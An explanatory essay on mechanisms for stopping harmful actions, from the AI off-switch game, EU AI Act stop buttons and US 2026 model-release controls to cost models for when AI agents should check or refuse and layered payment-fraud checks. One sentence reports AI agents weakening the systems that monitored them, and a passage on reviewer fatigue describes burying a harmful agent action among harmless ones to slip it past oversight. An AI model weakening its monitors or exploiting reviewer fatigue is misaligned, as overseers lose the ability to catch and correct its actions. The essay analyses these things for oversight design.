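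Their model of human error assumes that people rarely make mistakes when much is at stake. This looks optimistic for approval prompts, given the testers' results, though the testers had nothing of their own at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and shows that the robot's choice always depends on five statistics.

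The basic game also leaves out the cost of asking, including approval fatigue.

The game shows what a machine would do if it had the right goal and reasoned correctly about its uncertainty. It doesn't show that today's AI agents work this way. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. It is therefore safer to put the off switch where the agent cannot reach it, as Anderson required of a reference monitor in 1972, than to rely on the agent's reasons for leaving it alone.

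### Workers, overseers and regulators

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a fault can pull a cord to call a team leader. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point, then stops unless the leader has solved the problem and cancelled the call. The check is therefore fail-closed. The worker can see the fault, has permission to act on it and has the cord within reach. A mistaken pull does little harm, so the company can let every worker use the cord.

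Most workers have narrower legal rights. A US safety regulation protects employees who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, but only if there is no time to get an inspection and, where possible, they have already asked the employer to fix the danger. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory refused to walk on a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in 1980. The regulation lets workers withdraw their own labour but not halt the factory. The case also shows why a right to stop needs protection against punishment, since few people will use it if they lose wages for doing so.

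Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives a similar role to the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, such as systems that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and safely interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties, like the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, do not apply before December 2027.

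Together, the two articles cover authority, judgement and control, at least on paper. Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. But an overseer who receives hundreds of decisions a day could still end up in a responsibility vacuum, because they have a working stop button but no time to work out when to use it.

Regulators can stop a product across a whole market, but they usually have to act through the company that sells it. Under the AI Act, national authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that don't comply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever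 is higher.

| Who | What they can stop | Ability to judge | Control of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly-line worker | One production line | Sees the fault directly, but may not know its cause | Pulls the cord |
| Overseer under Article 14 | One AI system | Trained, but may have too many decisions to examine | Presses the stop button, if the provider built one that works |
| Regulator | A product throughout a market | Has experts, but often depends on the company for information | The company carries out the order, under threat of a penalty |

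### Who could block a model release in late 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely, because the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that the company had decided this alone, and that no government could have stopped it from releasing the model widely. Two months later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two other models.

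On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that directed officials to design a voluntary framework for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

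Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, sending Anthropic a letter under export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence before it gave any foreign person, even one of its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm called the step unprecedented.

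Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. To ensure it complied, the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, not only foreign ones. Models that run on the developer's own computers are easy to recall because the developer can switch off access.

The government had the authority and Anthropic controlled the mechanism, but they disagreed about the danger. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards. The company reviewed the technique and said it had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the concern, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had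 not published the letter. Outsiders therefore had only Anthropic's account of the evidence.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

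Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. About two weeks later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, after what had happened to Anthropic, such requests were voluntary in name only. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), originally a CNBC report, cites two people who said the administration was also choosing which organisations got early access. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases.

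The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group that opposes the administration, and it relies on one order and one request. But those two cases are enough to show that the government could stop or delay a release by a major American company. They don't show what standard it applies or whether it would do the same to every developer. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that it was still unpublished. (Conner also wrote the Center's analysis.)

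| Who | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can hold the model back | Can switch off a model it hosts, but cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded |
| An outside evaluator | Can advise | Can advise |
| The US government | Can ask for a delay, and can require a named company to get an export licence | Can require an export licence, as it did in June |
| The European Commission | Can ask the provider to restrict access in the EU | Can ask for a restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a provider that doesn't comply |

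Outside evaluators may understand a model's dangers well, but the developer doesn't have to act on their findings unless a law or contract requires it. For example, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations tested Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic then decided to release the model.

One proposed US framework would require the government's testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate a model before its release but still would not let CAISI block the release (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute concludes that the check would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. But even an evaluation finished on time would only delay the release unless someone else had the power to act on the result, as a court does in merger cases.

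A check before release matters most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Once people have copies, neither the developer nor a government can switch them all off. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the voluntary framework would leave out some of these models. That may be reasonable if cheaper models are also less dangerous, but a mistake about an open-weight model would be much harder to correct than a mistake about Fable 5.

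Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but they object to how it used that power. Anthropic wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president. Neither proposal had become law as of the Center's August analysis. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers the period to June 2026, the strictest state bills had also failed to gain support, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice had passed.

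### Agreements between states

No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, so an agreement between them to limit dangerous AI would need another way to deal with violations. The two countries could inspect each other and respond to any breach they found, or they could build the rules into AI chips so that the chips blocked violations.

Inspection is a form of audit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide it into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that each country uses its declared computing power as it claims, and that it has no large undeclared data centres. They describe six sources of evidence:

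- Security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do
- Devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- Sensors that measure a data centre's power use and similar signals
- Whistleblower programmes
- Interviews with staff
- Intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues think that each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. But many of the technical tools still need to be built or thoroughly tested. Until then, a determined state could probably get around the first three.

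Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare inspection with prevention in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They discuss a proposed processor, attached to each AI chip, that could either report what the chip had done or stop it from running forbidden work. For example, it might block the training of any model above a certain size unless the model had passed a safety test.

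Rules enforced by chips' software would have clear advantages over inspection. A government could not abandon them overnight, because it could not change the software on its own. In one version, every major power would have to sign each update. A smuggled chip would still obey the rules, whereas under inspection a state could claim that some chips had gone missing and use them in secret. If the rules were reliable enough, inspectors could also skip most data centres.

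Rules for chips to enforce are hard to write. A chip can count calculations, but it can't detect whether someone is looking for software flaws to repair them or to use them in an attack. If every major power has to approve a new rule, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. If updates need only a large majority, the other states could agree on a rule that slows down one rival's chips.

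A secret weakness in the chips would be worse. A state that found a way to disable the rules on its own chips could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted, and veto any update that would lift those restrictions. Under an inspection agreement, the rivals could drop their own restrictions as soon as they detected the breach. Aarne and Petrie therefore conclude that inspection would probably be more stable, as long as it detects violations quickly. They make an exception for a breach that could cause a catastrophe or give one side a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone could respond. Only prevention would help then, but they don't think such a breach is currently very plausible.

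Inspection can deter cheating only if a state has more to lose than to gain by restarting the race. Suppose the present balance of power is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, losing it is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1. If the first side to cheat has a 75 percent chance of winning any race that avoids catastrophe, and the race carries a 10 percent risk of one, then:

value of cheating = 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.91

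The value of cheating is slightly less than 1, so cheating isn't worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie reach a similar conclusion for the same chance of winning, value of victory and risk of catastrophe. But if a government thinks a catastrophe would be no worse than losing, the value of cheating rises to about 1.01, and cheating becomes worthwhile. An agreement might therefore depend as much on whether both governments believe in the danger as on how well they can inspect each other.

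States could also combine the two approaches by letting chips block the few activities that a simple rule can identify and relying on inspection for the rest. They could require each chip to have a licence that several governments renew regularly, and refuse to renew the licences of missing chips. Whoever controlled the licences could also shut down a rival's lawful computing, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

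Inspectors could miss tampering with the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. If a state had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one, and examining three in every 1,000 would raise this to 95 percent. But stealing a powerful model might take only one compromised device, which the larger sample would miss 99.7 percent of the time.

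## Choosing whether to act, check or refuse

Someone with the authority to stop an action still has to decide when to stop it. Allowing a doubtful action risks a loss, and refusing it gives up any benefit it would have brought. A check takes time or money and can be wrong.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that stored a shipping address 60 days ago. If the agent is sending printed documents, it should use the address without checking, because confirming it would be more trouble than the occasional lost parcel. If it is sending something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline to send the item if it can't. The address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, but a mistake is much worse in the second.

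### When a check pays

Their model uses five numbers:

- p, the chance that the action is bad
- L, the loss if a bad action goes ahead
- K, the cost of refusing
- c, the cost of the check
- r, the check's reliability, or the chance that its verdict is right

The model assumes that the check is equally reliable for good and bad actions, so its miss rate and false block rate are both 1 − r. If the agent follows the verdict, the average cost of each choice is:

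Act: p × L

Refuse: K

Check: c + p(1 − r)L + [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]K

The last formula adds up the fee, the losses from bad actions that the check misses, and the cost of all refusals, right or wrong.

Suppose the chance of error is 0.1, the check is 95% reliable, a refusal costs 10, a check costs 1 and a bad action that takes effect costs L. Of 1,000 proposed actions, 100 are bad. The check stops 95 of them and misses 5, and it also stops 45 of the 900 good ones. That makes 140 refusals, so the average cost of checking is 1 + 0.005L + 0.14 × 10, or 2.4 + 0.005L, per proposed action.

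Checking has a lower expected loss than acting when 0.1L exceeds 2.4 + 0.005L, which happens when the loss L is above about 25. Refusing has a lower expected loss than checking when 2.4 + 0.005L exceeds 10, which happens when L is above 1,520.

| Loss if the action is bad | Cost of acting | Cost of checking | Cost of refusing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2.5 | 10 | Act |
| 200 | 20 | 3.4 | 10 | Check |
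| 1,000 | 100 | 7.4 | 10 | Check |
| 1,600 | 160 | 10.4 | 10 | Refuse |

The check saves the most at a loss of 100. Acting and refusing would both cost 10 there, while checking costs 2.9.

### Losses too large for the check

The upper limit exists because the check sometimes approves bad actions. It approves 860 of the 1,000 actions, and 5 of those are bad, so a favourable verdict lowers the chance of error from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. If the loss is above 1,720, acting is worse on average than refusing even after a favourable verdict. The agent should then refuse whatever the verdict, so it has no reason to pay for the check. Between 1,520 and 1,720, a favourable verdict would justify acting, but the average saving is too small to cover the fee.

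A similar limit applies to small losses. After an unfavourable verdict, the chance of error is 68 percent (95 of 140). If the loss is below about 15, acting still loses less on average than refusing, even after that verdict. A check is useful only if its verdict could change the decision, so for losses this small the agent should act without checking.

A more reliable check raises the largest loss at which checking is worthwhile. With a reliability of 0.99, that limit is 7,920. A perfect check has no limit in this example, as long as it costs less than 9. A second check with the same price and reliability, used only when the first approves, raises the limit to about 25,000 if the two make independent mistakes. If the second always repeats the first one's mistakes, it only adds to the cost.

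The model is therefore a reason to be wary of the common policy of requiring a review for the most dangerous actions and allowing whatever passes. An ordinary review may not be reliable enough to justify an action that could destroy a company's only copy of its records.

Wang and colleagues built a gate for AI agents on this principle and tested it in two simulated environments. In the first, it let no harmful actions through and spent 34 percent less on checks than a version that chose its checks in advance. In the second, the gate approved a harmful action in 7.9 percent of cases, while an agent that always acted took one in 19 percent. The gate also reduced the share of tasks completed there from 35.5 to 28 percent.

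The gate depends heavily on good estimates of the chance of error. When it used uncorrected confidence scores, it never triggered a check, and 66 percent of cases ended in a harmful action. After Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores using cases with known outcomes, no cases ended in a harmful action. Someone also has to estimate the losses, and the simulations leave out some that are hard to measure, such as damage to a company's reputation.

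### The value of waiting

Refusing an action today may leave open the option of taking it later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this option is valuable when the action is irreversible and better information will become available.

For example, a landowner can clear a forest for farming in the first period or the second, but cannot restore it afterwards. Farming earns 60 per period, and the standing forest is worth 20 in the first period. Before the second period, researchers will report whether the forest contains something valuable, such as a plant that yields a medicine. There is a 40 percent chance that it does, in which case the standing forest will be worth 200 in the second period. Otherwise it will be worth 10.

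| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest now | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Preserve it permanently | 20 | 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 10 = 86 | 106 |
| Wait for the report, then decide | 20 | 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 60 = 116 | 136 |

An owner who considers only the first two choices will clear the forest. Waiting is worth 16 more, because the owner can keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it if not. Economists call this gain the *quasi-option value*, as the OECD explains in *Quasi-option value*.

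Waiting helps only if the owner learns something and can still act on it (Fisher, 1997, *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*). Without the report, the owner would face the same averages in the second period, and waiting would be worth at most 106.

By waiting, the owner gives up 40 in the first period to gain an average of 56 in the second. If waiting meant giving up more than 56, clearing the forest now would be better.

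Arrow and Fisher's result covers all-or-nothing choices. If the owner could clear only part of the forest, the prospect of learning more would usually favour clearing less at first. Economists have found exceptions, but *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the genuine ones are special cases and probably matter little in practice.

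### When delay does harm

Doing nothing can have irreversible effects too. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a $2 billion policy that would end the emission of a pollutant. Society can adopt it now or wait ten years to find out how harmful the pollution is. In today's money, waiting saves an average of $1.33 billion, because the policy may turn out to be unnecessary, but causes $1.24 billion in extra damage. Waiting is therefore slightly better. If the pollutant breaks down at 1 percent a year instead of 2, however, the extra damage rises to $1.49 billion, and acting now is better.

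For example, doctors give antibiotics early for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, even though bacteria do not cause every case. Lane, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality*, studied 19,515 children with sepsis. Of those given antibiotics within 330 minutes of arriving at hospital, 0.5 percent died of sepsis within three days, compared with 1.2 percent of those given them later. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of death were 3.4 times as high in the later group.

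That estimate is very uncertain (95 percent interval, 1.2 to 9.9), because the later group had only four such deaths among 351 children. The study was also observational, but it is still good reason not to withhold antibiotics for many hours until someone is certain they are needed, since a fail-closed check is a safe default only for actions that can wait.

### Rationing a reviewer's attention

The act, check or refuse model applies to one action at a time. When one person reviews many actions, each extra case can make later reviews less reliable.

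In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a guard program that scores the risk of an AI agent's actions and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer. The test used 125 coding actions, chosen mainly because they were hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case, to a minimum of 20 percent.

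| Cases before the reviewer tires | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending everything for review is less safe than letting some actions through unreviewed. These results come from modelling, not from a trial with human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that they follow directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to real reviewers, but the trade-off is plausible.

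Suppose a tiring reviewer still has 20 actions to check, each with a 10 percent chance of being bad. If reviewing one more action first makes the reviewer 2 percentage points less likely to catch each bad one, 0.04 more bad actions get through on average (20 × 0.1 × 0.02). If all bad actions do equal harm, the extra action is worth reviewing only if its own chance of being bad is above 4 percent, or somewhat higher if the reviewer might miss that one too.

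An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding a bad action among many harmless ones. In another of Turan's simulations, a guard sent 88 percent of routine actions to a reviewer who began to tire after reviewing 25. When the attacker put 50 harmless actions first, the reviewer approved the bad one 40 percent of the time. With a guard that sent only 26 percent of routine actions, the attack never worked until the attacker put about 100 harmless actions first. But the guard in this simulation always sends the bad action for review, and in practice a guard that sends fewer actions is more likely to let a bad one through unreviewed.

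### One payment, four kinds of check

Suppose an AI agent in a company's accounts department proposes to pay $50,000 to a new supplier. One danger is that the bank account belongs to a fraudster. Criminals often use fake or hacked email accounts to redirect business payments. The FBI put reported losses from this type of fraud at $3 billion in 2025.

The company could phone the supplier before paying. Assume that:

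- one such payment in 100 is fraudulent
- refusing a payment costs the company $1,000 in disruption
- a call costs $30, misses 10 percent of frauds and wrongly stops 2 percent of genuine payments

Paying without a check then costs an average of $500, refusing costs $1,000, and phoning first costs about $109.

The company might get some of the money back if it reported a fraud quickly. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* reports that 61 percent of the $833 million in domestic transfers covered by the programme in 2025 was frozen. Even if the company could recover that share, paying without a check would cost $195 on average, compared with about $78 for phoning first.

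A call is only one way to check the payment:

| Check | Latency | Coverage | Typical error | What it can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated: software compares the payment with the order, and the supplier's name with the account | Seconds | Every payment made through the software | Approves an account that a fraudster opened under a matching name | This payment |
| Human: an employee phones the supplier | Minutes to a day | Payments sent to that employee | Calls the number on a false invoice, or skips the call | This payment |
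| Statistical: an auditor examines a random 5 percent of payments each month | Up to a month | 5 percent of payments | Does not select this payment | Later payments with the same fault |
| Procedural: a second person must approve, and the first payment to any new supplier waits 24 hours | At least a day | First payments to new suppliers | The second person simply agrees, and nobody uses the wait to investigate | This payment, if someone objects in time |

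The EU's payee check could do some of the automated checking for a transfer in euros. If the name the payer enters nearly matches the name registered to the account, the payer is shown the registered name, according to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025). A dollar payment would need a similar service. Coverage may also be incomplete because businesses can opt out of the EU check, according to Meußer, Huertas and Siebrecht's *Verification of Payee requirements (VoP) under the EU’s Instant Payments Regulation (IPR)*.

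Employees can unknowingly make the fraud possible. In Baltimore, a fraudster tricked city staff into changing a supplier's bank details, according to CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*. The city sent $1.52 million to the wrong account and recovered $721,236 of it.

A sensible combination for the $50,000 payment would be:

1. One employee enters the supplier's bank details. Another confirms them by phoning a number from an independent source, such as an official company register.
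2. Software blocks any payment to an account that nobody has confirmed, or whose details have changed since.
3. The first payment waits 24 hours. A second manager reviews the order and the record of the call, and can cancel the payment during that time.
4. Each month an auditor phones a random sample of suppliers to find out what the other checks missed.

The employee makes one call per supplier instead of one per payment, which leaves more time to make each call properly. The software then applies the result to every later payment.

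If the software misses 50 percent of frauds, the call 10 percent and the manager 40 percent, and their mistakes are independent, only 2 percent of frauds get past all three. But all three checks may rely on the same supplier record. A fraudster who plants a false phone number there can answer the employee's call and confirm the false account. The account is then marked as confirmed in the software, and the manager sees a record of a successful call. If this happens in 5 percent of frauds, the combined miss rate rises to 6.9 percent (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), and most of the misses come from the shared record. An auditor who uses the same phone number will find nothing wrong either, so both the employee and the auditor need to get the number from somewhere the fraudster cannot change.

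Even if the bank details are correct, a real supplier might take the money and deliver nothing. The company can limit the loss to a $5,000 deposit by paying the other $45,000 only after the goods arrive.
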